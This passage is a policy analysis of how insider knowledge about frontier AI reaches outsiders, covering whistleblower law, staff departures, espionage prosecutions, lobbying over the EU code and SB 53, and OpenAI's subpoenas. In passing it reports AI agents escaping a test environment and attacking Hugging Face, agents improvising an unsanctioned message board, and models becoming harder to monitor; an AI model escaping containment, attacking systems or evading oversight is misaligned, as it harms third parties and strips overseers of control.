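Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay the auditors. A government agency would be better, because an association would still answer to the companies under review. Auditors paid independently would be less afraid of losing a client, but they would still need the developer's permission to see its models unless the law required the developer to provide access.

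## Employees, professional contacts and spies

Outside testers need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model, but many of the developer's own staff work with one every day. Some of what they know reaches outsiders through whistleblowing, which the law protects if an employee reports certain dangers to certain people. Much more probably gets out when people change jobs, attend conferences or talk to friends at other companies, within the limits of their contracts and trade secrets law. Spies secretly take information for outsiders who have no right to it. A claim about an unreleased model could come through any of these routes, so it helps to ask who passed it on and what they risked.

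### Whom California protects

SB 53, the California law that requires developers to report critical safety incidents, also protects some whistleblowers. Under *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025), a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for making a report, or use a contract to stop them from making one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53's safety and transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside safety organisations.

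Covered employees are those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says this could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Employees who aren't covered can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, such as their company's failure to report an incident.

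SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. Suppose an OpenAI employee had wanted to warn the attorney general in June 2026 about the message board that the company's agents had improvised. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agents could cause harm the law counts as catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths, and the message board alone would hardly have supported that belief. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person, according to LawAI.

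Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the employee who made a report on the investigation every month. They must also share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. These requirements could have helped at OpenAI, where news of the message board did not reach the leaders responsible for responding to incidents.

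The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a developer with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit is a greater deterrent. Once employees show that their report probably contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them even if they had not reported.

It is less clear what an employee's report would achieve. LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the developer hasn't broken the law. The public will also learn little, because employees' reports are as confidential as developers' incident reports.

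### The EU channel and the federal bills

The European Commission opened a whistleblowing channel to its AI Office at the end of November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can all use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Follow-up questions matter because an anonymous tip is hard to verify if officials can't ask for more detail.

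People who used the European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act in its first eight months had no specific legal protection against retaliation. That protection began on 2 August 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) explained at the launch. It comes from the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which Koivula and Koch say also covers suppliers, job applicants and former workers, and allows people to go public in some urgent cases.

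The EU protects reports of breaches of the AI Act, while California also protects reports of some dangers that are legal. The EU's scope may still be wider in practice, because the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks such as loss of control. An employee who saw agents escaping their test environment could argue that the company was failing in that duty, without having to predict 50 deaths. However, an engineer in San Francisco might find it hard to enforce European protection against an American employer.

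Congress has still not passed a law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with almost the same protections. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

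| | California SB 53 | EU rules | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers | Current and former employees, and probably contractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | Substantial and specific danger, a breach of federal law, or poor security that could let someone steal AI technology |
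| In force | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 | Not passed |

The bill's main advantage is its lower threshold. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that courts have not read "substantial and specific" danger as requiring a catastrophe. In the paper's example, an employee foresees an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack and warns the government, but current law might not protect them. The paper credits the June amendment with adding contractors, although Legal 500 lists them as covered by the original bill.

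A separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections. Its authors split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### What employees have revealed

One of the best-confirmed disclosures by an AI company's employee was about restrictions on speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The episode revealed that people who knew of dangers at OpenAI could lose a lot of money by describing them, a risk the company had not publicised.

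OpenAI backed down when it could have disputed Kokotajlo's description of the terms, which is strong evidence that he described them accurately. His stated reason for leaving is harder to confirm, because nobody could check in 2024 whether OpenAI would behave irresponsibly, as he had come to fear, when it came close to building AI as capable as people.

Resignation statements often mix facts and judgements. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI safety team, complained in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. An outsider can do little with that judgement except note who made it. Leike also said his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. This claim is more useful because a regulator could ask for OpenAI's records to check it.

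Employee departures can be a warning sign, but they are easy to misread. The publication Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI. The company had reportedly fired two of them for alleged leaks, so the count doesn't show how many resigned in protest.

An open letter with many signatures shows that a worry is common among people with inside knowledge, but the signatories may all be relying on the same few facts. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns. In 2026, 1,386 people signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed it, guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. A single engineer who could say which alert a company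 had ignored, and when, would give a regulator more to investigate than either letter.

### Hiring, conferences and private talk

Most information that moves informally between AI companies probably does so legally. California does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so researchers can move between rival developers within weeks. They may not take documents, but they remember which experiments failed. A rival would find that knowledge valuable and could seldom get it from published papers, which mostly describe successes.

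Information also spreads through social ties. LawAI mentions that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. Its concern is that a company could punish a whistleblower's husband or wife, but spouses who work for competitors can also share news at home.

Researchers at different companies also cooperate openly. According to a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang and her colleagues Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on a common standard for monitoring models' reasoning before OpenAI fired them in the autumn of 2026. Anyone negotiating such a standard will learn something about what each company's models allow, even if nobody reveals a technical secret.

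Some information about AI risks passes between the United States and China through unofficial meetings. Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and have published joint statements about dangers such as AI systems that copy themselves. The meetings can show each side which risks the other's experts take seriously. They reveal much less about what either country's laboratories are building, because the participants don't speak for their governments and may know little about unreleased models.

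Confidentiality agreements make informal information scarcer and less reliable. Someone bound by an agreement may hint that a former employer has made a breakthrough but be unable to describe the test that showed it. The listener then passes on the conclusion without the evidence. If five people repeat it, an analyst may mistake one source for five. A new employee's knowledge of their former employer also starts to go out of date as soon as they leave.

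Rumours are still useful for deciding what to investigate. A developer that hears a rival has a new safeguard can look for a paper or ask the rival about it. But a rumour alone should not trigger the clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies that depend on what rivals do.

Some people pass information to an intelligence service without knowing it. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned that a Chinese research institute was funding British academic work on AI and giving the results to China's main spy agency, Mint reported. MI5 said more than 100 academics may have unwittingly helped.

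### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that, according to prosecutors, he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files included details of Google's AI chips and of the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

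Prosecutors said Ding had meanwhile joined investor meetings for a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan, without telling Google. They also alleged that while Ding was in China, an intern used his identity badge to make it look as if he was at the office, which would have misled a company that relied on badge records to monitor its staff.

Reports of how much he took vary widely. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* puts the number at more than 500 files, while a later indictment alleged more than 1,000. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. If so, less than 1% of the pages contained trade secrets, and the larger totals are a poor guide to the damage.

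In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the country's first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, as reported in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the material, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

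Timing seems to have been the prosecution's main weakness. In November 2023, Ding circulated a document proposing to replicate Google's computing platform for "China's national conditions", and later that year he applied to a government-backed talent programme. Both came months after the last upload, so while they may show what he wanted to do with the files by then, they are weaker evidence of what he intended when he took them.

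The trade secret convictions stood, although Ding's lawyers had argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents and that nobody had shown he sold or used them commercially. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, well above the guideline range of zero to six months.

Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the State Department nonetheless imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities linked to him. The government does not have to meet the criminal standard of proof to impose sanctions, so the sanctions don't close the gap that Chhabria found. The case has established that an engineer stole Google's secrets while building a business in China, but not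 that the Chinese government received them or that they helped anyone build a better model.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October the FBI arrested one of OpenAI's engineers, a 35-year-old Saudi national. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. He has not been convicted, and his lawyer says he will fight the charge, according to Entrepreneur's *A Former OpenAI Employee Was Arrested for Bugging a Company Conference Room*.

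The criminal complaint alleges that he installed the recorder around 28 September in a room he was not authorised to use. Meetings there often covered research, product plans and dealings with government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Investigators say someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build an audio recorder and encrypt its memory card. On 5 October, security staff allegedly found a similar device in an unattended bag that also held his wallet and identification. Prosecutors also say the family had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia.

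No public evidence shows who would have received the recordings. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, described an alleged attempt by "a Saudi national" to steal sensitive communications, but the man's nationality does not prove that Saudi Arabia was involved. He could have been working for a government, for a competitor or for himself.

The device doesn't provide much evidence either. OpenAI called it sophisticated and said it had advanced encryption. The complaint identifies it as a small circuit board, which was on sale for $14 according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device*. Both descriptions could be accurate, since anyone with programming skills can add encryption to a cheap board.

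OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). But OpenAI has not said whether the recorder, which was apparently in place for about two days, captured any meetings.

### Are the agencies keeping up?

In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The FBI's 2023 estimate that Chinese-backed hackers outnumbered all its cyber staff by at least 50 to one offers some support for this claim. But those hackers have many targets besides AI companies, and their number does not show how much AI technology China has obtained.

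Court cases are no better as a measure. Mint reports that careless methods have led to scores of arrests of people working for China, so the known cases probably overrepresent the clumsiest spies. Some suspicions never reach court. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an October report in *The New York Times* that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing Nvidia chips, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China's foreign ministry called the allegation unsubstantiated. Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at Britain's foreign intelligence service, told Mint that nobody had offered solid evidence either way.

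### What secrecy costs

Letting fewer people see sensitive material is an obvious defence against spies. If Ding's lawyers were right that many Google staff could open the files, tighter access might have prevented the theft. But restricting access to a safety report also leaves fewer employees who could notice that something in it is wrong. Anthropic accepted some loss of scrutiny in July 2026, when it reduced the number of staff who must receive its unredacted risk reports.

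Monitoring staff has a similar drawback. OpenAI says it used its own models to identify who planted the recorder. A company could use the same methods to identify who contacted a regulator, and employees who know this may not trust a promise of anonymity. Retaliation would be illegal in many cases, but the employee would have to discover it and go to court.

OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang shows how hard it can be to tell a security measure from an attempt to silence critics. The company fired the three safety researchers the same week it found the recorder, though no public evidence connects the two. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated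 with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Korbak believed the real reason for his dismissal was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. That warning matters because METR relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out why they had attacked Hugging Face. In an open letter, the three researchers said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a press report about new OpenAI model designs that would be harder to monitor, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

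OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. The full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI agreed that developers need an industry-wide commitment to keep frontier models monitorable, but did not say whether its new designs would make monitoring them harder.

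Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not described the breach and the researchers say they don't know what it was. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors. The effect on other employees is harder to observe, because any who now avoid talking to outside researchers are unlikely to say so.

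SB 53 would have given the three little help with their contacts at METR, because the law does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. Legislators could extend protection to disclosures made to approved evaluators, and require those evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential. Developers could also reduce the uncertainty by stating in writing what each employee may share with an assessor. Employees who kept to those terms would have a defence, and the company could still act against those who did not.

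Companies could also guard some kinds of information more closely than others. A competitor could profit from the chip designs Ding stole, and regulators rarely need them. An account of how agents escaped a test is more useful to regulators and other developers, and much of it can be shared without revealing the model's weights or code. Keeping both equally secret protects a company from spies, but it also hides incidents that could embarrass the company.

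Whistleblowers can also help to catch spies. Grassley's bill would protect employees who report security failures that could let a foreign government steal AI technology. Under such a law, a Google engineer whose manager had ignored a warning that confidential files were easy to copy would have been protected if they took it to the government.

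## How developers follow the rules being written

Developers can learn much of what regulators intend from public sources, because legislatures and agencies publish drafts, hold hearings and ask for comments. Large companies employ policy staff to follow this work. They also hire former officials, who know how an agency usually reaches decisions, and join trade associations, which read drafts and negotiate for many members.

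Some companies also pay for think tank membership. The Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels charges corporate members €15,000 to €30,000 a year and offers them access to its task forces on EU policy, according to *Coded for Privileged Access* by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. Small organisations find it much harder to keep up. An unnamed source at a non-profit told the Observatory that the largest technology companies had more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined. This is an impression rather than a count, but many of those organisations relied on one or two people to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

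### Drafting the EU code

The code sets out practical steps developers can take to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies. The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the code in four working groups, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The code was due by 1 May 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), but was not finished until July.

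| Date | Open to all participants | For model providers only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting | |
| 23 October 2024 | | First workshop with the experts |
| November 2024 | First draft | |
| December 2024 | Second draft | |
| January 2025 | Written comments due on the 15th, working groups from the 13th to the 17th | Workshop planned for the week of the 20th |
| March 2025 | Third draft, with written comments due on the 30th | Further workshops offered |
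| June 2025 | | Private talks with leading developers |
| 2 July 2025 | | Meeting to see the final version |
| 10 July 2025 | Final version published | |

The European Commission gave model providers their own workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them. Its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that the experts would ask guiding questions under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised every participant high-level minutes.

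The timing of the workshops helped the providers, who discussed the code with its drafters before the first draft appeared. According to the schedule in the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, they would meet the drafters again in January, after the deadline for written comments. In these meetings, a company could learn which requirements the drafters were determined to keep and which they might soften, and an outsider could hardly learn that from a published draft.

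Providers reportedly also saw the final version early. *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to a meeting on 2 July, eight days before publication. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) describes complaints from several members of the European Parliament that most providers had reportedly received the full text, while Parliament was not consulted on significant late changes.

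Even the favoured companies did not know everything. In June, MLex, a news service that covers regulation for businesses, reported that leading developers still did not know what the critical copyright provisions would say. On 30 June, the Commission told EU governments in a presentation that companies signing the code would get a grace period. MLex had seen the presentation by the next day (Bertuzzi, 2025), so its subscribers learned of the plan before the code was public.

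### The complaint of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, published their complaint about the process in April 2025, based on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobbying papers. Fifteen American companies were reportedly invited to the provider workshops, making up nearly half of the invitees. Other participants had to submit questions in advance on an online platform and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They could not unmute themselves and could react to speakers only with emojis. Sources said they never received the promised minutes.

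Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which describe workshops reserved for providers. The Commission could have defended the workshops more convincingly by arguing that the companies that must carry out the tests know best whether they are practical, but that would not explain why the other participants received no minutes.

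In January 2025, Google described the opposite imbalance to the Commission, saying that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true, but most of those participants never spoke directly with the drafters. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* announced plans for additional workshops with civil society and companies that build on others' models. According to a participant from the rights group Article 19, the organisers said at the civil society workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

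It is harder to show that access changed the text. Google and Microsoft used identical wording in papers asking for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. The shared wording suggests that the companies coordinated, perhaps through a trade association. Their lobbying may have worked, but the drafters could have had other reasons for the change. The companies also sent these papers to EU governments rather than presenting them in the workshops.

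The companies also had a bargaining advantage that did not depend on the workshops. The Commission wanted prominent companies to sign the code, and Meta had said in February that it would not. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), by a former Commission director and a policy researcher, argues that treating signatures as the measure of success let companies dilute the code by threatening not to sign. But the companies did not get everything they wanted, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, still called the final version too prescriptive.

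A second complaint concerned the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Sources told the Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the code. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partnership award in 2024, and another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025. The complaint alleges a conflict of interest, which is easier to support than a claim that the consultants passed information to their clients.

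### Reading SB 53 as it changed

California's SB 53 left a much better public record. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and appointed a group of experts to recommend a replacement. Their final report, published in June 2025, gave developers an early indication of the new law's contents, including transparency rules and incident reporting.

Legislative staff then tracked the changes for anyone who wanted to read them. For a hearing on 11 September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) listed the ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The main ones were:

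| Subject | Earlier version | By 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Those categories require harm |
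| Risk assessments of internal use | Disclosed publicly | Summarised confidentially for the state |

A developer could use this list to plan for the final law, and outsiders can use it to see what the opposition achieved. The changed definition of an incident mattered within a year, when California officials judged that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold.

The committee also printed the arguments of organisations trying to influence the bill. Anthropic supported it. CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another trade group, opposed it unless legislators made further changes. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations before facing penalties. They also wanted a more flexible 15-day reporting deadline, since a company might not know all the facts by then. Rivals and campaigners who read their letter could see which provisions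 the industry would probably fight next.

These records can be out of date. The latest amendments had appeared in print less than a week before the hearing, and the committee warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions.

The lists of supporters and opponents also omit some lobbying. OpenAI was on neither list, but it had written to the governor's office while negotiations continued, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU code. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the public learned of the letter in early September, when a former AI policy researcher posted it online. SB 53 has a similar but narrower provision on equivalent federal rules, though the similarity doesn't prove that OpenAI's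 letter was the reason for it.

Lobbying filings would not have revealed the request either. Companies that lobby in California must report their spending and the bills they tried to influence, but not the changes they asked for. The EU's transparency register gives a range for an organisation's annual lobbying costs but doesn't break them down by law. Both sources help to identify who is lobbying and roughly how much they spend, but are a poor guide to what a company wants.

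### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI began serving subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on non-profits that had criticised it. It issued them as part of its defence against Elon Musk, who was suing to stop its conversion into a more conventional for-profit company. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven non-profits said they had received one.

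Many of the subpoenas asked about links to Musk, but they went much further:

- The Midas Project, a watchdog with a single employee, had to name all its funders and say when and how much they gave. OpenAI also wanted its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure.
- Encode, a three-person group that co-sponsored SB 53, faced a demand for all its documents and communications about the bill or its "potential impact on OpenAI". A sheriff's deputy also served a subpoena on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at his home.
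- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly had to produce its communications about SB 1047 and about another California bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial competitors. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and, Kwon said, had not fully disclosed its funding. He said subpoenas are a standard way to gather evidence. He also said the other groups had seemed to oppose the restructuring too and could in theory have Musk's backing. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only offered comments to harmonise the bill with other standards.

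Calvin said Encode received no money from Musk and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk, but objected that OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

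Kwon's explanation fits the questions about funding much better than those about legislation. Encode's brief gave OpenAI a reason to ask who was paying for it, but Encode's private discussions of SB 53 had little obvious bearing on Musk's case. They could have helped OpenAI follow the bill by showing which legislators were wavering and what compromises its supporters would accept. The Midas Project's files included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, so handing over the files could have exposed people who had spoken about the company.

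Litigators often start with broad demands and negotiate them down, so the breadth of OpenAI's requests does not prove that the company meant to intimidate. But James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying with such requests or fighting them would be expensive. Encode found lawyers who worked for free. Johnston said every insurer he approached refused him legal cover, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

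OpenAI seems to have gained little information from Encode, which refused to hand over any documents and, Calvin said, had received no response by October. In August a judge in the Musk case had said the court was reconsidering its decision to allow one line of evidence-gathering, after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain through it. The comment suggested concern about the company's approach, but the judge was not ruling on its demands to the non-profits. OpenAI later won the trial against Musk, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) noted in May, but the victory does not settle whether the company had good reason to ask a campaign group about a state bill.

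### What each side knows

California's expert group acknowledged that the laboratories know the most about their models' capabilities and risks, and pointed to the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about cancer. The same imbalance affects how rules are drafted. If a company tells an official that a safety test is impossible or would cost too much, the official may have no way to check.

Such claims deserve some scepticism. Nemitz and Oueslati recall that Google once said it could not handle requests to remove search results under Europe's right to be forgotten, and now deals with hundreds of thousands a year. Later objections may still be true even though that one was exaggerated, so a regulator can ask for the evidence behind them.

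Competitors can also help regulators test a claim. While trade associations objected to SB 53's burdens, Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. This was useful evidence that the requirements were workable, but Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because rules based on its existing practices would cost it less than they would cost a rival starting from scratch.

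Developers can be unsure how rules will be enforced. MLex reported that when the EU code came out, companies had to decide whether to sign it "without the full picture" because the Commission had not settled the length of the grace period. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in 2026, developers could not be sure which of their rivals were under scrutiny.

Secrecy is easier to defend in an inquiry than in rulemaking. A company that knows in advance which records investigators want could prepare a favourable account or delete records. But companies need to know what a rule will require before they can prepare to follow it.

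The Super Intelligence Force's demand for incident disclosures in October 2026 probably surprised Anthropic, which had told federal officials about its models' visa applications only the day before. The task force adopted its charter six days after the demand, so even a large policy team would have had little to read in advance. Officials may have warned some companies privately, but a short public consultation would have let every developer ask what the demand required.
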